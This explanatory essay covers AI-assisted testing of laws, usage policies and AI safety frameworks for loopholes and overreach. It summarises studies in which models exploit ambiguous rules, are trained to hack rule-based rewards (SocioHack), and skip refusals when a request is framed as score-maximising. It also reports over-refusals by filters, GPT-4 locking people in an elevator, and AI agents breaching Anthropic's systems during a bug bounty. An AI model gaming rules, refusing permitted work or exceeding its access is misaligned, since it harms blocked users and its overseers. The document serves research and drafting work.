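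Few loopholes in an AI law would do that much damage, but finding them takes a similar skill, following a definition through to all the duties that depend on it. To test this skill in AI models, lawyers made small, plausible changes to real acts. One change narrowed some definitions so that conduct most people would expect to be illegal no longer was. Six models read the original and altered acts and had to explain what had gone wrong. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved 10% of the puzzles, with a margin of error of 13.5 percentage points. The test was easier than real work because the lawyers had cut the acts down to the relevant sections, but its scoring was harsher because a model got no credit for finding a different, genuine flaw.

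Those models date from mid-2025. Newer benchmarks test current models on legal work, though not on finding loopholes. Google's Argon scored 50.8% and Anthropic's Fable 50.6% on a benchmark from micro1, an AI evaluation company. Every model was better at spotting a legal issue than at finding the governing law or applying it to the facts. The best of 27 models scored 55.29% on Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* under strict marking. A drafter can therefore expect a model to be more useful for pointing out a suspicious clause than for deciding whether the loophole is real.

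The prompt can also ask the model to act for a client who benefits from a particular reading. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) wrote tax rules of the form "A and B or C", which can mean two things depending on how the reader groups the words. They asked models to act for a taxpayer, then swapped the tax rates so that the other reading became cheaper. Some models switched to the cheaper reading. The experiment tested the models, but a drafter can use the same method to test a text. If a model advising a company reads "general wellness information" broadly when that saves the company money and narrowly when it doesn't, the phrase is too loose.

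### Tax shelters

Tax authorities publish lists of schemes they consider abusive, so researchers can test models on known loopholes. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, reconstructed 36 American schemes in a dataset called Shelter Check. They gave two models the relevant laws, the taxpayer's situation and the goal, and asked for a scheme. A tax expert judged that OpenAI's o1-preview produced a fully workable answer in 11 of the 36 cases, and Claude 3.5 in seven. One of o1-preview's schemes appeared to be new, because a thorough search of court decisions and official documents found nothing like it.

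The researchers helped the models a lot by picking out the relevant laws beforehand. A drafter can give the same help by supplying the draft along with the statutes it refers to.

In related tests, Blair-Stanek and colleagues asked whether a scheme was "correct", meaning it would succeed under the law, or merely "viable", meaning a taxpayer could argue for it. Viability is the better test for a drafter, because Stephen's bad-faith reader needs only an arguable case.

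### SocioHack: training a model to profit under a rule

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, June 2026) showed that a model can find loopholes without being asked. Its benchmark, SocioHack, contains 72 simulated settings. For 32 of them, the researchers took real rules, such as those on insider trading, drug patents and airline tickets, and removed later amendments that had closed loopholes. Another 20 are invented institutions with planted loopholes, and the last 20 move those institutions to fantasy worlds.

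The experiment used *reinforcement learning*, a kind of training that makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. Each round had four steps:

1. The model reads the rule and the scoring system, then writes six strategies in ordinary language.
2. A second model acts as a simulator. It turns each strategy into actions, works out their consequences under assumptions hidden from the first model, and calculates a score.
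3. Training pushes the first model towards the strategies that scored best. A strategy that breaks an existing patch earns nothing.
4. Each successful loophole becomes a new patch, which the model must obey in the next round.

After ten rounds, an AI judge compared the strategies with the amendments the researchers had removed. *Recall* is the share of those amendments whose loopholes the model had found, and *precision* is the share of its strategies that matched one of those amendments. The other methods in the table were also limited to 60 strategies but did not retrain the model.

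| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Training over ten rounds | 61.25% | 90.85% |
| Asking for 60 strategies at once | 53.75% | 84.34% |
| Combining and mutating the best strategies | 53.44% | 78.73% |
| Repeated prompting, with patches added each round | 42.81% | 79.32% |

Two people checked 100 of the AI judge's comparisons and agreed with each other on 83. A third person settled the other 17, and the AI judge matched the final human answers on 93 of the 100 (kappa 0.86). People also accepted 89.8% of a sample of the simulator's interpretations of what a strategy involved.

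Training clearly beat repeated prompting, but it beat a single large batch of requests by only 7.5 points. In the fantasy settings, the batch did better, with 60.6% recall against 52.1% for training. A ministry that can't train its own model could therefore get much of the benefit of training by asking for many strategies and keeping them all.

The figures for real rules may also overstate how well the method works. News reports and policy documents had already described these loopholes, so the model could have read about them during its original training. In the drug patent setting, it found loopholes in roughly the order in which American law had dealt with them, then found some that Congress has only debated, which could reflect either foresight or memory. The fantasy settings are better evidence that models can find loopholes they haven't read about, although people had planted those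 loopholes for the model to find.

The judge's matching could also be lenient. It matched a single plan for buying cheap airline tickets to nine of the ten later amendments because the plan combined many familiar tricks. A drafter would have learned less from that plan than from nine separate strategies.

SocioHack can't show how many unknown loopholes a search would miss, because its answer key contains only those that regulators had already noticed. A strategy that matches no amendment counts against precision, yet Liu and colleagues also count it as "novel". After removing near-duplicates, they found that about 13% of the strategies for real rules matched no amendment. Some of these may be real loopholes and others mistakes, and only an expert could tell which. The simulator also leaves out most of what a regulator or court might do in response.

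### Patches that close the wording but not the loophole

Liu and colleagues also let the model continue for 100 rounds in five of the real settings. In most of them, its scores peaked early and then fell, which suggests that the patches made evasion less rewarding. But the model kept finding loopholes, as many as 65 in one setting. Its later strategies often repeated the same trick in wording that seemed more compliant with the patch, as happened with drug patents and credit cards. Many patches had banned the visible result that earned points but not the arrangement that produced it.

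Suppose a model finds that a company can stay under the chatbot clause's threshold of 100,000 users by running three brands, and proposes this patch: "A company may not offer the same chatbot under more than one brand name." The company could then have three subsidiaries offer one brand each. The loophole exists because the clause counts users per chatbot, so a better patch would add up the users of every chatbot that the company and its affiliates run. The British government made a similarly narrow fix when it stopped employers from paying bonuses in shares, and employers switched to paying them in wine.

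Heavier penalties didn't solve the problem either. When Liu and colleagues multiplied the penalties in the scoring system by up to 20, the model took longer to find its first loophole but eventually found almost as many. This is weak evidence about deterrence in general, because a real company has more to fear than a low score. But it suggests that raising the fine is not a substitute for fixing the text.

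### Simulated lawsuits

Some abuses consist entirely of permitted steps. *LegalSim* (Badhe, 2025) simulated lawsuits in which each side could choose from 13 moves, such as requesting documents, filing a motion or offering to settle. Software applied the rules of procedure, and a simulated judge granted motions and punished abuse at set rates. One tactic that emerged was to mix moderate, repeated document requests with settlement offers, which ran up the opponent's costs without triggering a penalty. Someone checking the rules one at a time could miss this tactic, because the harm comes from repetition.

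LegalSim's results are less convincing. A program trained by trial and error won 74% of its games, counting a settlement as half a win, while a language model choosing moves directly won 43%. Yet the trained program's overall rating was far below the language model's. The average exploitation score was 24.6 with the most lenient sanctions and 25.7 with the strictest, although Badhe writes that stricter sanctions reliably reduced exploitation. Badhe did not compare the results with real court records, so LegalSim is more useful as a design to copy than as evidence about courts.

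### Translating the rule into code

*Rules as code* means writing a rule in a form a computer can carry out. A program can then try far more combinations than a person could, and it won't skip a condition because the sentence was long.

In *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?* (2025), Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles translated a small set of company and tax rules from several countries into a computer model. In the model, a multinational could set up subsidiaries and license a patent between them. A program built many such company structures, kept those that did business in all four modelled countries, and ranked them by after-tax profit.

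These structures all did the same business, so their profits should have been nearly equal, but they fell into distinct levels. Plans in the most profitable group relied on two Dutch tax provisions about five times as often as plans in the group that used them second most. This pointed to half of the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", a scheme that multinationals used from about 2000 to 2020. The other half emerged only when a second program looked for company structures that the most profitable plans shared.

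A drafter could use the same approach on an AI law by describing companies that pose the same risk and comparing what each would pay to comply. If the costs differ widely, the clauses that the cheapest compliance plans rely on are the first ones to check.

Fratrič and colleagues also show how a repair can do harm. They calculate its value roughly as follows:

> net benefit = gain from blocking avoidance − loss from blocking legitimate conduct

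The second program produced a rule for recognising avoidance with a precision of 0.833, so about one in six of the plans it would have blocked were not avoidance. This calculation measures overreach, although "avoidance" in the simulation meant only profit above a chosen level.

The weak point of this method is translating legal rules into code. Fratrič and colleagues found that even the larger language models of early 2025 were not good enough at it. Even a perfect translator would have to decide what a term such as "medical advice" means before the program could start, and the search would then find faults only in that interpretation. Drafters can encode several interpretations and compare the results. They can also use this method only for the parts of a draft that are already close to code, such as thresholds, deadlines and formulas.

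### One agent for each fault

A model that only searches for loopholes will tend to push a draft towards overreach, because the easiest way to close every loophole is to ban more. Drafters can correct for this by having a second model search for overreach.

*Loophole* (Rappazzo, 2026), a talk given in July, presents an open-source game built this way. The player writes some moral principles, and one AI agent turns them into a legal code. A second agent looks for conduct that is immoral but legal, and a third looks for conduct that is moral but illegal. A judging agent repairs the code if the player's principles make the answer clear, and otherwise asks the player to decide.

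Rappazzo's example is a code about the use of his DNA. The loophole agent generated a case in which an insurer trained a predictive model on data derived from DNA, which the code didn't cover. The overreach agent generated a case in which a researcher discovered that a donor had a rare but treatable disease, and the code prohibited the researcher from saying so. The judge fixed the first problem itself and referred the second to Rappazzo.

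An online explainer, also called *Loophole*, describes a further step that would help any drafter. After each change, the judge rechecks all the cases it has already settled to see whether the new wording has undone an earlier fix.

Drafters could use the design on a bill by replacing the moral principles with a statement of the bill's purpose and a list of cases they have already decided. They should expect suggestions rather than findings, since Rappazzo calls the tool a game and gives no figures on how often its agents are right. He has also extended it to bills by simulating US senators. In one trial, the system reworded a Medicare bill until its predicted support rose from 50 votes to 52. This tests whether a bill would pass, not whether it would work, and vaguer wording might win votes.

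### Why overreach has had less attention

Overreach is harder to search for than loopholes, partly because nobody profits from it in a way that a program can measure. A tax scheme saves a specific sum and a SocioHack strategy earns a score, but when a cautious company withholds the message "call an ambulance", the user suffers and the company gains little. Yew and Demirchyan's *Red Teaming the Law* treats testing a regulation as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. That fits loopholes well, but overreach can leave both the regulator and the company worse off.

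Researchers also lack examples of overreach. Legislatures amend laws to close loopholes, and tax authorities list the schemes they oppose, but a company that drops a harmless product out of caution leaves no such record.

Psychologists and legal scholars have a simple way to create the missing cases. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes an experiment about a ban on shoes in an apartment, meant to keep the floor clean. Someone who walks in wearing brand-new shoes breaks the words of the rule but not its purpose. Someone with very dirty bare feet does the reverse. A drafter can ask a model to fill in the same four boxes for any clause:

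| | Within the purpose | Outside the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| **Within the words** | An unapproved insulin dose | "Call an ambulance" |
| **Outside the words** | The same dose labelled "general wellness information" | A pharmacy's opening hours |

The top right box contains overreach and the bottom left contains loopholes. Asking for 20 cases in each gives both faults equal attention.

AI judges have biases that affect the search for loopholes and the search for overreach differently. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tested five models on 56 rules and found that most read rules broadly by default. Such a model is well suited to the role of overzealous reader, but as a judge it may miss loopholes because it assumes the rule covers them. More than one judge is needed because, on 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more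 than half of the scenarios.

*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026), which used OpenAI's rules for its own models, reports that AI judges find a rule violated less often when they see it among all the other rules than when they see it alone. A drafter should therefore test each clause both alone and within the full draft. It may also help to make the judge work through the legal conditions one by one. *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (2026) describes tests on Germany's law against incitement to hatred in which language models working alone flagged too much because they confused offensive speech with illegal speech. Adding a coded structure of the law's conditions improved the results.

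### False alarms and expert checking

Blair-Stanek and colleagues altered one step in each of their 36 tax schemes so that no expert would think the scheme could work. When asked whether the altered schemes would work, OpenAI's o3 accepted 12, Gemini 2.5 accepted 14 and Claude 4 accepted 20. The models sometimes invented facts that would make a scheme work. They rarely rejected a real loophole, accepting 34 or 35 of the 36 original schemes.

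These error rates matter a lot when most candidates are wrong. Suppose a search produces 200 possible loopholes, of which 20 are real. A judge with Claude 4's error rates would pass about 19 of the real ones and 100 of the false ones, so only 16% of the candidates sent to an expert would be real. Newer models probably do better, but a judge that passed just 10% of the false candidates would still send the expert 18 of them along with the 19 real loopholes.

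Asking the stricter question of whether a scheme is legally correct reduces false alarms but also misses some real loopholes. Without an expert's analysis, the same three models called only 22 to 31 of the original schemes correct.

Asking a model to check its own work is not enough. In SocioHack, the trained model recognised only 37% of its own loopholes as exploitative. It was good at recognising strategies that raised an obvious legal or ethical problem, but bad at recognising loopholes in vague procedures or in the way two institutions interacted. A different model, told to refute each claim, would probably be a better filter. Each claim should list every step and quote the exact words it relies on, so that a program can at least confirm that the quotations are in the draft.

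An expert still has to make the final decision. Hariri and Ho (2025), in *AI for Statutory Simplification*, tested models against tables of unemployment insurance law that US government lawyers spend six months compiling every year. The models helped with preliminary research, but were far less accurate than advocates of automatic simplification had promised. Each scheme in Shelter Check took a specialist lawyer at least nine hours to construct and verify, and many such lawyers charge more than $1,000 an hour. Drafters with a small budget could have the expert start with the claims that several models made independently, as long as some time remains for claims that only one model made, since one of those may be a new loophole.

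### Who else can run the search

Companies can use the same tools once a draft is public. *Can we rely on law*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI will spread loopholes faster by giving everyone access to help that once required expensive legal advice. Models' safeguards may not prevent this. In the SocioHack study, models often refused a blunt request to "hack this system", but almost never refused when asked to get the highest score under the rules.

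Researchers have responded by holding material back. Blair-Stanek and colleagues published five of their 36 schemes and shared the full set with researchers at the US tax authority. Liu and colleagues withheld strategies that someone could use against rules now in force.

Publishing a rule as code may also help companies evade it. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulated companies that learned by trial and error. Their conduct clustered closer to the legal limit when the rule was machine-readable (a score of 0.411) than when it was ambiguous (0.367). A version designed to resist gaming lowered the score by 0.032 and reduced harm to consumers, at no extra cost. These differences are modest and come from a simulation. Drafters who encode a rule for testing don't have to publish the code.

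Keeping a draft secret is also risky, because the person looking for loopholes may be the one writing the law. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Law* (2025) warns that AI could write laws with thousands of special cases and hide favours to powerful interests in them. Outsiders could also use AI to search for those favours, as Ilves used it to look for mistakes in Estonia, but only if they can see the bill before the vote.

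Drafters have the advantage of searching the text first, while it is still easy to change. They lose that advantage after adoption, when a company can search the same text with a newer model. It therefore makes sense to save the prompts and test cases and rerun them whenever a much stronger model comes out.

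## Testing usage policies and the rules given to AI models

A company can test the rules it writes for its own AI much more thoroughly than a legislature can test a bill. The rules are read mostly by software, so the company can run that software on thousands of cases and count the mistakes before adopting a clause. Testing is also more necessary, because few of the people affected by a mistake can challenge it. A customer as large as the Pentagon can fight a usage policy, but a nursing student whose question about doses gets no answer will probably give up.

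### Who reads a company's rules

A company may use the same sentence in its rules to train its AI model, to filter requests or answers with a separate system, and to guide staff who decide whether to close an account. The model, the filter and the staff may apply that sentence differently. For example, the model might correctly treat a question about password attacks as homework, but the filter might still block its answer.

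*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* explains how a rule shapes a model under Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic. A model answers a request, a copy of it criticises the answer against one randomly chosen principle, and the first model revises the answer. The developer then trains a model on the revisions. At each step a model interprets the principle, and that interpretation affects how the finished model behaves.

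Courts also have to interpret vague rules, but they follow earlier rulings, consult records of what the legislature wanted, and can strike down a law that is too vague. Constitutional AI has no equivalent safeguards. In the paper's example of what can go wrong, researchers told GPT-4 to operate an elevator under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. The city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus, and a couple wanted to go to the lobby. GPT-4's response was to lock them in the elevator for their own safety.

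### Finding flaws through disagreement

If several models have learned to follow the same clear rule, they should behave alike. A request that divides them may therefore reveal a fault in the rule. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, tested this idea in five steps:

1. They took 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations and drew 150,000 random pairs.
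2. Three AI models wrote requests that made it hard to satisfy both values in a pair, including versions in which the user clearly favoured one of them. In one, a user wants to promise the board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. This gave more than 410,000 usable requests.
3. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered them.
4. For each request, Claude 4 Opus described a range of possible answers, from 0 (strongly against a value) to 6 (strongly for it). The researchers used this scale to score the real answers.
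5. They measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores, using whichever of the two values divided the models more.

For example, if five models score 6, 6, 3, 0 and 0, the standard deviation is about 2.7. The researchers counted 1.5 or more as high disagreement, which is only possible if at least two models' scores differ by three points or more.

They then checked whether disagreement was a sign of flaws in OpenAI's *model specification*, the company's rules for how its models should behave. Three AI judges read the whole specification and decided whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with it. If five quite different answers all seem to break the rules, perhaps no answer could comply.

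| Requests tested | Share where the judges flagged all five answers |
|---|---|
| Random sample | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all 12 models | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 5.1% |

In the last group, the share rose from 0.7% for the least divisive requests to 9.7% for the most divisive. A drafter who read 1,000 of the most divisive requests would find about 97 of these suspicious cases, compared with 11 in 1,000 chosen at random.

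Some of the cases exposed contradictions between instructions in the specification, such as to "assume best intentions" but also to avoid giving dangerous information. When a request could have come from either a researcher or a criminal, refusing broke the first instruction and answering could break the second. Other cases exposed vague wording. When asked about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, one model gave an answer focused on fairness and another gave one focused on the market, and the judges found that neither had an "objective point of view".

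Searching for disagreement doesn't reveal every flaw. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the specification told them to present any point of view on request. Either the specification or the models' behaviour was wrong, but a search for disagreement would have missed the problem. When a user wanted to make a weapon for self-defence, all five models rightly refused to explain how to build a gun, but only some suggested legal ways to stay safe. The judges passed every answer, and the specification didn't distinguish a helpful refusal from a useless one.

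The judges were not very reliable either. Their Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement like Cohen's kappa, was only 0.42. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the answers, while OpenAI's o3 flagged 35.5%. The judges may also have missed violations, because AI judges flag violations of a rule less often when it appears among many others. But their disagreements are useful to a drafter. In one case, o3 flagged an explanation of how banks assess loans for lacking a disclaimer about financial advice, while Claude treated it as plainly educational. Adding a sentence on when a disclaimer is necessary could settle the disagreement.

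### Rewriting a clause until readers agree

Once a drafter has found an unclear clause, a program can suggest better wording. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* gave one model 12 ways of reading a rule, adapted from methods that American courts use, such as reading the words narrowly or reading them broadly. The model then used each one to decide whether chatbot conversations complied with the rule.

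The researchers measured disagreement by *entropy*, which is 0 when all 12 readers agree and 1 when they split six to six. A split of 11 to one scores about 0.41. In each of up to ten rounds, a second model proposed ten rewrites and the program kept the one with the lowest average entropy. In another version, the researchers trained the rewriting model by reinforcement learning and penalised large changes to the text. The table gives three of the best rewrites, scored on 5,000 new conversations.

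| Original duty | Entropy | Rewritten duty | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "discourage and oppose torture" and other cruelty | 0.265 | "not promote or condone" it | 0.027 |
| "respect everyone's privacy" and other rights | 0.345 | "not infringe upon" them | 0.096 |
| "minimize overall threats to humanity" | 0.413 | "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity" | 0.033 |

The first two rewrites turn a duty to do something into a duty not to do something, which probably explains much of the improvement. A strict reader could say that a chatbot explaining how to cook pasta broke the original rule, because it did nothing to oppose torture, but not that it promoted torture.

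The new wording also requires less. A chatbot summarising the history of torture arguably had to condemn it under the original, but could stay neutral under the rewrite. Most of the seven people who compared the texts saw no substantial change in meaning, but a drafter who wanted the condemnation would disagree. The third rewrite is not obviously clearer than the original, despite its low score. The researchers accept that their method doesn't guarantee the result the rule's author intended, so drafters still need to compare the readers' answers with their own, as in a trial application.

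A company can also reduce disagreement without changing the rule, by telling readers how to interpret it. For instance, it could specify whether a usage policy's list of banned activities is complete or only gives examples. In a separate test with five different models, disagreement was at or near its highest when the models had no instructions on how to interpret the rules.

### How a small error rate blocks thousands of people

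Even a clear clause can cause overreach if the filter that applies it makes mistakes. Suppose a company receives 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are abusive. Its filter catches 95% of the abusive requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 49,995 | 9,949,005 | 9,999,000 |
| Total | 50,945 | 9,949,055 | 10,000,000 |

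Fewer than 2% of the requests the filter flags are abusive, even though the filter sounds accurate. Catching every abusive request would barely change that share, because harmless requests far outnumber abusive ones. Halving the false alarm rate would raise the share to 3.7%. For half of the flags to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag only about one in 10,500 harmless requests.

Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens after a request is flagged. If the filter only makes the chatbot ask what the user is working on, 49,995 false alarms may be worth tolerating to stop 950 abusive requests. If each flag closes an account, the company could lose nearly 50,000 innocent customers. Staff could check the flags first, but at two minutes each that would take about 1,700 hours.

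An average false alarm rate can also hide a much higher rate for one group. If 100,000 of the requests came from people doing legitimate security or biology research, and half of the false alarms were on their requests, the filter would block a quarter of what they sent while hardly affecting anyone else.

### Wrongful refusals and blocked researchers

Real filters do seem to make such mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude 4 Opus, which had a filter for dangerous biology, refused outright far more often on biological topics than on others. One refused request was only for a study plan in synthetic biology. Some larger models also refused a request for code with "unsafe" types, a standard feature of the programming language Rust, while smaller ones correctly treated it as harmless. These models date from 2025 or earlier. The researchers chose requests to which the models responded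 differently, so the examples don't show how common wrongful refusals are.

Better wording can't fully solve this problem in cybersecurity, because a defender and an attacker may type the same request, so the company needs to know who is asking. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email to a successful applicant, says that activities such as basic penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) "will no longer be blocked by default" for the approved account. Anthropic offers three levels of access. The first is for defensive work and is open to individual researchers, the second is for professional teams that attack systems with permission, and the third covers critical systems such as power grids.

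Verification lets a company keep a broad ban for unverified users without stopping professionals. But a volunteer who has just discovered a flaw may have to wait for approval, and a criminal may take over an approved account. The company could test for delays by submitting applications on behalf of a student, a freelancer and a researcher abroad, then timing the replies.

A contract can block researchers as effectively as a filter. Members of Anthropic's Glasswing programme use its Mythos model to find security flaws. American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* reports that Anthropic changed the terms so that members could pass findings to smaller banks outside the programme. Josh Gottheimer, a member of Congress, had argued that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent risks. He urged OpenAI to make the same change to its programme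 for vetted security researchers. Keeping new flaws secret from attackers can also leave a small bank or hospital that runs the same software unaware of them. A drafter could have caught this problem by asking what the terms would require of a member who found a flaw in another organisation's system.

### Bans and appeals

Wrongful account bans are harder to count than wrongful refusals. Suppose a company closes 1,000 accounts, 100 of the owners appeal, and 40 win. If the company reported that 4% of its bans were mistakes, it would be assuming that all 900 people who didn't appeal were correctly banned. If they were all innocent, the true figure would be 94%. The company can get a better estimate by having someone who took no part in the original decisions review a random sample of all the bans.

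An appeal also works better if the notice names the clause and the type of conduct, because an innocent customer can't rebut a notice with only the words "you violated our policies." These details may also help an abuser adjust, but the company could name the clause while withholding the exact request that triggered the filter.

Anthropic says that it regularly updates its usage policy and filters based on how people use its models. This is a sensible way to find new kinds of abuse, but it is less likely to reveal overreach, because people who leave after a wrongful refusal no longer appear in the usage data.

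### Anthropic, Cathedral and the meaning of "minimally required"

Companies also write rules for outsiders who test their systems. In a *bug bounty* programme, a company rewards people who report security flaws and usually promises not to sue those who follow its rules. In October 2026, Anthropic and the security startup Cathedral disagreed over whether Cathedral had followed the rules.

Yildirim's *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (2026) reports that Cathedral's AI agents took less than 12 hours to find ways into Anthropic's internal systems through flaws in other companies' business software. Cathedral said these gave access to meeting transcripts, salaries and Slack messages. Anthropic confirmed access to a "limited set" of its systems. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Washington Post, says Anthropic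 accused Cathedral of breaking some of the bounty rules and not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral said it had kept its data access to the absolute minimum.

Cathedral and Anthropic could both find support in the rules that Anthropic had published in May. Researchers were not to exploit a flaw beyond what was "minimally required to reasonably prove" that it existed, and were to avoid looking at data or messages, except by accident. But they also had to provide "a working proof of concept" and could combine several flaws "to demonstrate impact". Cathedral could argue that nobody can prove salaries are exposed without opening a salary record. Anthropic could answer that a list of file names would have been enough. Anthropic has the stronger argument about the Slack messages if the agents opened them deliberately, but it's less clear what "by accident" means when an agent opens files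 that no person told it to open.

The rules were also unclear about other companies' software. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, a separate 2025 document, excludes systems that third parties own or run. The May bounty rules don't state this exclusion, though they refer to assets defined elsewhere. A researcher who read only one of the documents could easily misjudge what was allowed.

Both documents let Anthropic alone decide whether a researcher acted in good faith. A company needs some protection from spies who pose as researchers, but an overzealous company could withdraw its promise not to sue because a finding was embarrassing. Naming an outside arbitrator in advance would reduce that risk.

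Alex Stamos, the security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the Post. According to 凤凰网, he thought the researchers had found a serious problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better. He may be right even if Cathedral broke the rules.

A more exact clause could have avoided part of the dispute. Anthropic could place a harmless marked file in each sensitive system and accept a copy of it as proof of access. The clause could then forbid researchers from opening anything else and require a person to approve each step an AI agent takes after gaining access. This would not work in systems Anthropic had overlooked, which are where researchers are most useful.

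### Microsoft's draft code

Companies can also ask the public to look for faults before a model learns the rules. Microsoft AI opened a public consultation on its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which sets limits on the behaviour of Microsoft's own MAI models, on 14 September 2026 (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*). The draft is 37 pages long, according to Revell (2026) in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, and Microsoft wants the code to guide its models from 2027.

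The consultation is well timed because Microsoft can still easily change a sentence before training. After training, it might have to retrain a model to remove the effects of a bad sentence. But a consultation mostly collects opinions rather than decisions about specific cases.

One part of the draft, for example, would require a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Few people would object to that, but the rule could be misread. If a model can't book a train because the usual website is down and uses another approved website instead, an overzealous reader might call that a workaround. A model trained on this reading would give up too easily. A bad-faith reader might say that a model forbidden to delete a file hasn't broken the rule if it asks another model to delete it. Microsoft could send commenters 20 such cases and ask what the model should do in each.

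### A test procedure for one clause

The procedure below uses the clause "Do not help users attack computer systems." A small team could do the first four steps in a few days.

1. **Write down the purpose and the right answers.** As in a trial application, the drafters first decide about 40 cases themselves. Half should be requests that the model ought to answer, such as a student's question about how a famous virus spread. Some should be pairs that differ only in whether the user has the owner's permission.
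2. **Have several models apply the clause.** Each model should read it alone and within the full policy, once narrowly and once broadly. The drafters then compare the models' answers with one another and with their own.
3. **Attack the wording.** A red team tries to get forbidden help by claiming to have permission, calling the attack fiction, or splitting it into harmless-looking questions. Security professionals try to get ordinary work past the clause and report what it blocks.
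4. **Rewrite the clause and test it on new cases.** The drafters also rerun the old cases.
5. **Run the filter on past requests without blocking anyone.** People then check a random sample of the requests it flags. With the error rates above, only about nine in a sample of 500 would be abusive. Sampling the requests it doesn't flag would reveal little, because only one in about 199,000 would be abusive. To measure detection, the company has to plant abusive requests of its own, and these may be easier to catch than real ones.
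6. **Choose the penalty after seeing the error rate.** A filter that is usually wrong can still prompt a question to the user, but it shouldn't close accounts by itself. The company should calculate the false alarm rate separately for groups such as nurses and security researchers.
7. **Test the appeal route.** Staff can use test accounts to appeal against deliberately wrongful bans and record how long a person takes to reply. New York's helpline lost three quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring software, and a company's appeal form could fail in the same way.
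8. **Repeat the tests after each change to the model, the filter or the clause.** A new model may read the same sentence more broadly than the old one did.

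## Testing the safety frameworks of AI companies

A company can test a usage policy on thousands of requests and count the mistakes. It can't test a safety framework that way, because its leaders apply the framework only to major new models, perhaps a few times a year, and they usually want to release the model. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that had published frameworks by December 2025. METR had found earlier that every framework it studied used capability thresholds.

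Drafters can test a safety framework by rehearsing a difficult launch. Suppose a company plans to release a model on Thursday, and a rival released a similar one on Monday. One test puts the model's hacking skill just above the framework's threshold, and another just below it. The safeguards required above the threshold would take six more weeks. One tester plays an executive who wants to launch on Thursday without breaking the framework's wording, and must cite the sentences that allow it. A second tester plays a cautious compliance officer and looks for sentences that would stop harmless work.

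### Who decides, and on what evidence

The executive first needs to know whom to persuade. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which dates from April 2025 and was still in use in September 2026, staff recommend safeguards, but "OpenAI Leadership can approve or reject these recommendations", and a committee of the board provides oversight. The executive may therefore need to persuade only a few colleagues. "Oversight" could mean that the committee has to agree before a launch or that it can review the decision afterwards, so a tester should ask which applies.

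A company can also change who makes the recommendations without changing the framework's text. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. A framework could prevent such disputes by stating who does the assessment and who has the authority to reassign them.

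Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust helps choose the company's board. According to Anthropic's log of changes, the trust has also been able since April 2026 to request an outside review of the company's risk reports and to approve the choice of reviewers. This makes it harder for executives to pick a friendly reviewer, but neither power lets the trust veto a release.

The two conflicting test results give the executive more discretion. Anthropic had a similar problem in February 2026, when it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like", and published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. OpenAI has sometimes treated doubt as a reason for caution. It applied its "High" cybersecurity safeguards to the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex even though it said it lacked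 "definitive evidence" that the model had reached that level. A framework could require such caution by stating that a model counts as above a threshold until the company shows otherwise.

Google DeepMind (2025) describes a process that ends in "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". The executive would want to know who makes those determinations, and whether anyone has written down beforehand what result would be unacceptable.

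Outsiders may not be able to check the evidence even when a company invites them in. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR study how much AI was speeding up its research, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had a good reason, since it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. A company could use redactions to hide embarrassing results, but METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. A drafter who allows redactions should give assessors a similar right.

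### What counts as deployment

If a framework requires safeguards only before "deployment", an executive can avoid them by calling a launch a research preview. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, separates research, internal deployment and external deployment. Researchers must keep a model in an isolated environment. Internal deployment requires alignment tests and close monitoring, and external deployment adds protection against misuse by the public. The division is sensible, but someone has to decide when a model moves from one stage to the next, and the executive will call the work research even when 300 engineers are using an unfinished model to write the company's software.

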